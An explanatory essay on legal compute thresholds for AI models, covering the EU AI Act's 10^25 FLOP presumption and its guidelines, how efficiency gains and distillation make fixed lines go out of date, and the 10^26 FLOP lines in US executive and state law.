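# Legal thresholds tied to AI capability, and how fixed lines go out of date

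## What a capability threshold is and how it goes out of date

Under European Union law, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with slightly more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has duties that a company using slightly fewer does not. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the company above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Some real models fall close to the threshold on either side. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports that the language model Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10^25 operations and Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, about a fifth less, though a reduction of that size does not make a model harmless.

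Many AI rules impose a duty, a ban or a loss of rights when some fact about a model, or about work that people do with it, passes a set point. Legislators write most of these rules, and AI companies have written some for themselves. The European number is a bright line, a rule that depends on one clear fact and leaves little to judgment. It is also a proxy. Legislators worry about what a model could do in the wrong hands or outside human control, and they count operations because those are easier to measure than capability. The proxy goes out of date because AI developers keep changing what a given number of operations can achieve, while the number in the law stays the same until someone with the power to change it does so.

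### Rules and standards

Legal scholars worked out the basic trade-off between rules and standards long before anyone regulated AI. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, a general test that someone must apply case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by cost and timing. Legislators settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, which usually makes rules more expensive to create. A judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards, so people must first predict how the test will apply to them, and the official must then work it out again. Kaplow also expected that people would be more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

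Legislators give up accuracy at the edges, because a rule can catch cases they never meant it to cover (over-inclusion) and miss cases they did (under-inclusion). Kaplow separated this problem from timing, since a rule can be as detailed as its drafters choose to make it. A compute rule could, for instance, set one threshold for chatbots and another for models that design proteins.

Drafting a rule is worth the effort if legislators do it once and thousands of people can then apply it more easily. When technology moves fast, the facts behind a rule can change every year, and legislators must then keep redrafting it or let the errors accumulate. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) proposed several remedies, including "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may soften a rule's hard edges. The main difficulty is deciding which revisions are legitimate, because a revision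 can either repair a rule or make it ineffective.

### Inputs, abilities and contributions

The 10^25 threshold is set on an input, training compute. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and it rises with spending, which keeps small firms out of scope. They still call it an imperfect proxy and would use it mainly as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the filter needs an updating mechanism.

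In the strict sense, a capability threshold is defined by something a model might do, such as giving a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. Stronger safeguards apply once a model can do it. Anthropic's safety triggers work this way. Such a threshold is much more directly related to the harm than a count of computing operations is, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and testers can disagree about what a result means. Many tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with a baseline of the tools they would otherwise use.

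Other rules depend on contribution, meaning how much of a result is due to a human rather than a machine. Patent and copyright offices face this question when someone has used AI to make an invention or a picture. These rules tend to be standards that use phrases like "significant contribution", and contribution has no unit of measurement.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It does not measure how fast the hardware performs them.

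For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about 2 (one multiplication and one addition), and working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more.

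Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, which matches Epoch AI's figure and is nearly four times the European threshold. If Meta had stopped training at 4.1 trillion tokens, the same architecture would have been just under the threshold.

Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full capacity. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week. A real run would need more because chips idle part of the time.

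Outsiders have more trouble telling whether a model crosses a threshold. Where a developer publishes too little for either calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold, although the model's actual compute was below it. There is also no settled view of which compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Since then, training models to reason at length has become standard practice at the leading companies, and developers publish little about how much compute this later stage takes.

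### How the proxy drifts

A threshold can go out of date in three ways: its proxy becomes a worse measure of the risk, its baseline changes, or someone rewrites it once it binds, meaning once it forces someone to do something burdensome that they would not otherwise do.

Compute thresholds go out of date mainly because algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that a given amount of compute produces more capability. Researchers measure this as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year. If that factor is 3, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP needs 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later. If the largest training runs grow by 4× to 5× a year, they become 16 to 25 times larger over the same two years.

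Suppose legislators set a compute threshold of 10^25 because the most capable models of the day used that much and had abilities that worried them. Two years later, a developer can reproduce those abilities with a ninth of the compute and owe no duties, so the threshold is under-inclusive. It also catches developers whose models use perhaps a twentieth of the compute of the leading ones. If the aim was to burden only frontier developers, meaning those at or near the most capable level of the day, the threshold is over-inclusive too. Legislators would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^24 to keep covering the original abilities, but raise it to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 to keep covering only the frontier. No single number can do both, because the two corrected thresholds are 144 to 225 times apart.

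Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026), which focuses on catastrophically dangerous models, concludes that the threshold must fall as efficiency improves, and that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model. Heim and Koessler also see efficiency gains as a reason to lower the threshold, but they would consider raising it if models above it turn out to pose limited risk or if cheaper compute pushes many small developers over it.

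### How fast the two rates run

The growth of training compute is the better known of the two rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts it at 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses 5×. Individual models fit the trend well enough. Compute rose 22-fold in just under two years, from an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025.

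It is harder to tell whether the frontier has kept that pace since. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, hardly more than Grok-3. But companies disclose so little that the largest known run may not be the largest. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Another reason to expect slower growth is that training runs may soon stop getting longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, beyond which they stop making economic sense. Developers could make up the difference with more chips. The long-run figure of 16 to 25× could easily be too high for any particular two years.

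The rate of efficiency improvement is much less certain. The 3× in the example comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, for which Epoch AI now gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined models' test scores with their compute and release dates, and found about 9× a year among the most efficient models, with a range of 3× to 40×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tracked the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute. The weighted average across levels was 60× a year, and the median was 16×. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found only 1.6× a year with training data and model size held fixed. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2×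 to 50×, but Ho warns that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed two years later for an ability that took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9× | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10^23 |
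| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 1,400 after only two years. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions, since the lowest figure excludes gains from better data and the others mostly include them. Much of the rest comes from a lack of evidence, because companies keep their compute figures private and models outgrow the standard tests too quickly for anyone to follow one test for long. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly on about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the rate of efficiency gains in a model of whether AI research could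 accelerate itself, and finds that existing estimates disagree more about this rate than about any other input, by an order of magnitude.

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. That is a fair description if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, but if it falls tenfold, a threshold set at one annual review will be ten times too high by the next.

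The averages may also mislead about which developers benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depended heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, but the new analysis suggested it could be as little as 20-fold for runs of around 10^16 FLOP. Most of the measured gain came from two changes, the switch to the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If that pattern holds, models trained below a compute threshold will reach the capabilities it was meant to capture more slowly than the headline rates imply, and in jumps. The experiments were small, though, and Ho points out that the results for large models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

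In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A rule that counts only the operations in the final training run would classify such a model as harmless.

### Moving baselines and rewritten lines

Thresholds based on abilities avoid this sort of drift, but the result depends on the baseline. Suppose novices complete 20% of some laboratory tasks with a search engine, 35% with last year's chatbot and 40% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the search engine but only 5 over the chatbot. A company that updates its baseline every year might never find a large uplift, even as the help available to novices keeps growing. A company that keeps its baseline fixed will eventually attribute to a new model help that anyone can get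 elsewhere. A fixed baseline is suited to measuring how much danger AI has added overall, and an updated one to measuring how much one more release would add. If a threshold doesn't specify which baseline to use, people will tend to choose whichever is convenient.

Thresholds based on human contribution have the same problem. Once every engineer drafts with an AI, an examiner who asks what a person added beyond ordinary practice is applying a different test than ten years earlier, even though the wording is the same.

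Rewriting a threshold has more to do with incentives than with measurement. A threshold well above every existing model imposes no compliance costs, so few people oppose it. At 5× growth a year, the largest training runs cross a tenfold margin in about 17 months. The threshold then applies to companies that have lawyers and a reason to want it changed. They may well be right, since regulators by then know more about models of that size than the drafters did, and the original number may have been a poor guess. But compliance costs begin at about the same time as evidence about risk becomes available, and either could motivate the same amendment. A revision is more likely to be honest if the people making it can point to something new they have learned about the danger, and if they would have tightened the threshold had they learned the opposite.

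How easily a threshold can be updated depends on who has the power to change it. A company can amend its own safety policy by internal decision, so its thresholds are the easiest to keep accurate but also the easiest to drop. A number in a statute stays until legislators vote again, unless the statute lets someone else change it. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a formal procedure called a delegated act.

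## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP line

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), lawmakers had built the Act around AI systems and the contexts in which people use them. When ChatGPT and similar models appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for the models themselves, with compute thresholds to identify them.

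These rules have two tiers. Every company that develops a general-purpose model and supplies it in the EU (a "provider") must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The heavier duties, such as model evaluation and incident reporting, apply only to models with "systemic risk", and the 10^25 threshold is part of the test for that risk. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless the model has systemic risk.

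### The test behind the number

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, since the most advanced models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability.

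Under the article's second paragraph, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Legislators thus used a fixed number as evidence that a model meets a test that changes over time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the threshold was about half of that model's estimated training compute, so crossing it was good evidence that a model was near the frontier. The threshold is now about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute, so a model can exceed it and still be far from the most advanced.

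In Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, legislators called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and described 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold" for the Commission to adjust over time.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. They report the estimate to two significant digits and explain how they calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking the model's compute, in case later training pushes it past the threshold.

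With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still has the risk they are meant to reduce. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end that day, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

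A provider may also have to base its rebuttal on forecasts of the model's benchmark scores, because it submits the rebuttal with its notification, which may be due before the model is trained. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers can be reasonably certain one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will cross the threshold. It adds that what a developer knows at that stage may be of little use for assessing risk. A rebuttal seems most realistic for a company that never set out to match the leading models and can show this from its plans.

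### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that has used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The criterion for market impact has its own fixed threshold, and the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

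Designation exists because compute misses some sources of danger. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists reach, scalability and scaffolding as reasons a less advanced model could still pose systemic risk. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in many steps. In a later FAQ on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months, but it must give new reasons.

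In principle, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could also meet the high-impact test directly, without any designation, but the Commission has yet to specify by delegated act the benchmarks that would show this. Until it does, according to the guidelines, a provider has to notify the Commission only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it has heavily modified a model that already has high-impact capabilities. So below 10^25, the Commission or its scientific panel has to find dangerous models itself.

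### The power to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission writes a delegated act itself, using a power granted by legislators. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than passing a new law.

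The article doesn't specify whether the number should go up or down. Its examples of developments that could justify a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, can support moving it in opposite directions. The words "state of the art" and a test that compares each model with the most advanced ones suggest that the number should rise with the frontier. It would still have to be well below the compute used in the largest training run, because some developers match the leaders with much less.

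"Shall" in Article 51(3) sounds like an obligation, but "when necessary" lets the Commission decide when to change the threshold. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act has no formula for adjusting the number automatically. Article 51(3) also sets no deadline for the Commission to review it. It would therefore be difficult to fault the Commission for waiting.

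### What the 2025 guidelines added

The Act left open which models count as general-purpose and when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission answered both questions with compute thresholds in guidelines it published in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

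The Commission decided that a model trained with more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, should count as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. It based this number on a recital in the Act that names a billion parameters as a sign of generality. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. The Commission had proposed a different value in its consultation, but changed it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were academic and non-profit research projects that the Act should not cover.

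In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission calls the 10^23 criterion "not an absolute rule". Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, because it does one narrow job. A smaller model that can competently do many different things may still qualify.

Both thresholds depend on what counts as training compute. Recital 111 includes everything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the Commission also treats whatever the same provider does to a model after its main pre-training run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider cannot restart the count by calling each update a new model. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge concludes that smaller, more efficient variants of a large model will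 still count as general-purpose if the large one did. This narrows the distillation loophole for companies that distil their own models, but does much less about outsiders who train a small model on the answers of someone else's large one.

### A modifier near the one-third line

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if this training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

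Suppose a company wants to adapt Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A third of that is about 1.26 × 10^25, which the company would reach after 5.2 trillion tokens of further training.

| Further training on | Operations | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.6% | No |
| 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 32% | No |
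| 5.5 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 | 35% | Yes |

In the last case, the original model already has systemic risk, so the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. In the first case, the company is far below the limit even with 100 billion tokens, which is a large specialist collection. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

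The company in the middle case used 1.2 × 10^25 operations on the modification alone, enough to trigger the systemic-risk presumption if it had trained a model from scratch. But because it modified an existing model and stayed under the one-third limit, it has no obligations by that criterion. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change is significant.

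If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. If Meta had published neither its compute nor the figures needed to calculate it, the modifier's limit in this example would fall from 5.2 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion.

### Which models the threshold catches

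Very few models exceeded 10^25 operations in 2023. GPT-4 was the first, and Inflection-2 ended up almost exactly at the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. LexisNexis reports that Epoch's estimates include models from American developers, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from a European one, Mistral AI's Large 2. The number must be higher by now, but outsiders cannot give a reliable current count because several leading developers no longer disclose their compute. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. Such a list could resolve much of the uncertainty, but none appears to be public yet.

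Capable models below the threshold include Qwen-2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which in January 2025 roughly matched o1, a model above the threshold, on mathematics and coding tests. R1 was also below the threshold unless that extra stage took twice as much compute as V3's pre-training.

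### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it towards the kinds of answers that score well. Both steps take computation. Recital 111 covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, so this computation should count towards the threshold. A model with 8 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would be over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25. Measuring the computation is harder than deciding whether it counts. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies making models that specialise in reasoning, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its methods or how it divided its compute.

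A company can get better answers from a model without adding to its training compute, by letting it use more compute at run time and reason for ten times as long about a question. People can also combine models. The law firm Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which six openly available models built on one another's answers and together beat GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on a test of how well models follow instructions. The firm found it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a combination. Under the Act, the Commission would probably have to rely on designation to cover these cases, though some researchers have proposed separate rules for run-time compute.

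Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

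Their study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned from outside experts and published together in October 2025. The others cover how to recognise a general-purpose model, when a modified model becomes a new one, how to measure high-impact capabilities and safety with benchmarks, and how to measure reach. None of the six represents the Commission's official position.

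Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations. They argue that a 10^25 threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to evaluate thoroughly, and would review the threshold twice a year. They also discuss tying it directly to the largest known training runs. But they admit that the choice of number is not purely scientific. It also depends on whether the Commission wants early warning of new abilities or supervision of every model that has a given ability, and on how many models its staff can examine.

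GPT-5, one of the leading models of August 2025, took about 10^26 operations to train, roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute. That is almost exactly the proposed new threshold, so a slightly more efficient rival could have fallen below it.

### What changed in 2026

The 10^25 threshold has not changed. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components in products. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real". The Omnibus did not amend the threshold. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks every passage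 that the Omnibus amended, and nothing in Article 51 or Article 52 is marked. No delegated act appears to have changed the number since.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. The AI Office must therefore have a working view of which models belong in that group, but that view is not public.

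*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents. It also covers an open letter from three civil society groups, whose signatories included members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

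As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly designated any model below the threshold, and no provider above it was publicly known to have successfully rebutted its classification. The Commission may have handled some cases confidentially, but as far as outsiders can tell, the heavier duties have been assigned based on the threshold alone, and neither procedure for correcting it has been used.

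### Whether to keep a rebuttable presumption

CERRE objects that a threshold based on a single measure departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical method over another. A developer that gets its results from a very large training run has more legal obligations than one that gets the same results from clever use of data or long reasoning at run time. Ansari adds that the EU has no independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. Both criticisms are correct, and raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would resolve neither.

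The best argument for the presumption is that it puts the work on the developer, which knows better than any official how much compute it is using and whether its model is meant to compete with the leading ones. If the threshold wrongly covers a model, the developer has the evidence and the motive to object. Despite their doubts, Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment.

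However, each additional model above the threshold takes up the AI Office's time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter. Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Each year, the threshold also extends to smaller companies. In 2024, Fenwick & West quoted an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^25 operations would cost $7 million to $10 million. A company that can afford this may still struggle to pay for model evaluations and a legal argument about systemic risk.

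The Commission could deal with much of that problem without changing the threshold. It could readily accept rebuttals for models that are clearly a generation behind, and publish its reasons so that later applicants can reuse them. Capable models below the threshold are a harder problem, because their developers have no reason to come forward, and raising the threshold would put more models below it. If the Commission does raise it, it will need to get much better at finding capable models that used little compute.

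## The 10^26 FLOP line in American law

American lawmakers set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The number first appeared in an executive order in October 2023, then in a California bill that was vetoed, and it is now in the laws of three states. Lawmakers have kept the number while changing almost all the surrounding rules, including who has duties above the threshold, what those duties are and who may change the threshold.

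### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained or planned to train with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". They also had to report how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. Counting integer operations closed an easy loophole, since chips can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers.

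For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought a small specialised model could be dangerous in a way that a chatbot of the same size was not. Both numbers were provisional, and Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with technical conditions and update those regularly.

The general threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, so no model known at the time reached it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which was trained with more than four times the compute set by the general threshold. In the same month the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual formula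 for training compute gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. None of the state laws that followed has a separate threshold for biological models.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors.

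The cost test would have made the threshold rise as computing got cheaper. Jack Clark estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost $7 million to $10 million, so $100 million would buy 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^26. If prices then halved, a developer could use 2.0 to 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The rising threshold would have protected smaller companies but also exempted more capable models every year. A state agency could have reset the compute number by regulation from 2027, while the $100 million would have changed only with inflation.

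Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. His point about small models is good and applies to any compute threshold, but it is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left California covering none.

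### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, advised against using compute alone. The experts considered compute the most attractive of the measures based on cost, but for most purposes they would combine it with others, such as the results of risk evaluations or the number of people who use a model. They also wanted policymakers to be able to change the number, and to replace the measure when it stopped working. They were doubtful about general tests of a company's size, such as its number of employees.

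The report also shaped the next law's requirements. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it is the source of California's present approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

### SB 53

Wiener wrote the report's findings into a new bill in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, among its opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

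The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute thus specifies which training counts toward the threshold, which the European Commission had to do partly through guidelines. The definition does not mention computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the European count includes.

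Under the law, a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA would probably fail that test however much compute it used. So the law Newsom signed leaves out the small, specialised models he had cited when he vetoed the earlier bill. Legislators acknowledged part of this gap in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

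SB 53 has two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

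The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that provision.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a larger change before it took effect. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. In that version, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute in total.

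Hochul signed the act on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, largely copy California's definitions. They replaced the compute-spending test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

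The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no longer has a distillation clause. A company that trains a cheap model on a frontier model's answers now has no obligations under the law for that model, unless training it takes more than 10^26 operations. The original clause tried to address one of the best-known weaknesses of compute thresholds. Hochul said the amendments were made for clarity, and nothing in that reason suggests that distilled models had turned out to be safer than legislators thought.

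New York's law still differs in some ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs. Accredited universities are exempt when they do academic research.

Illinois used the same compute and revenue tests in SB 315, which became law in July 2026, and added annual audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary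 of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

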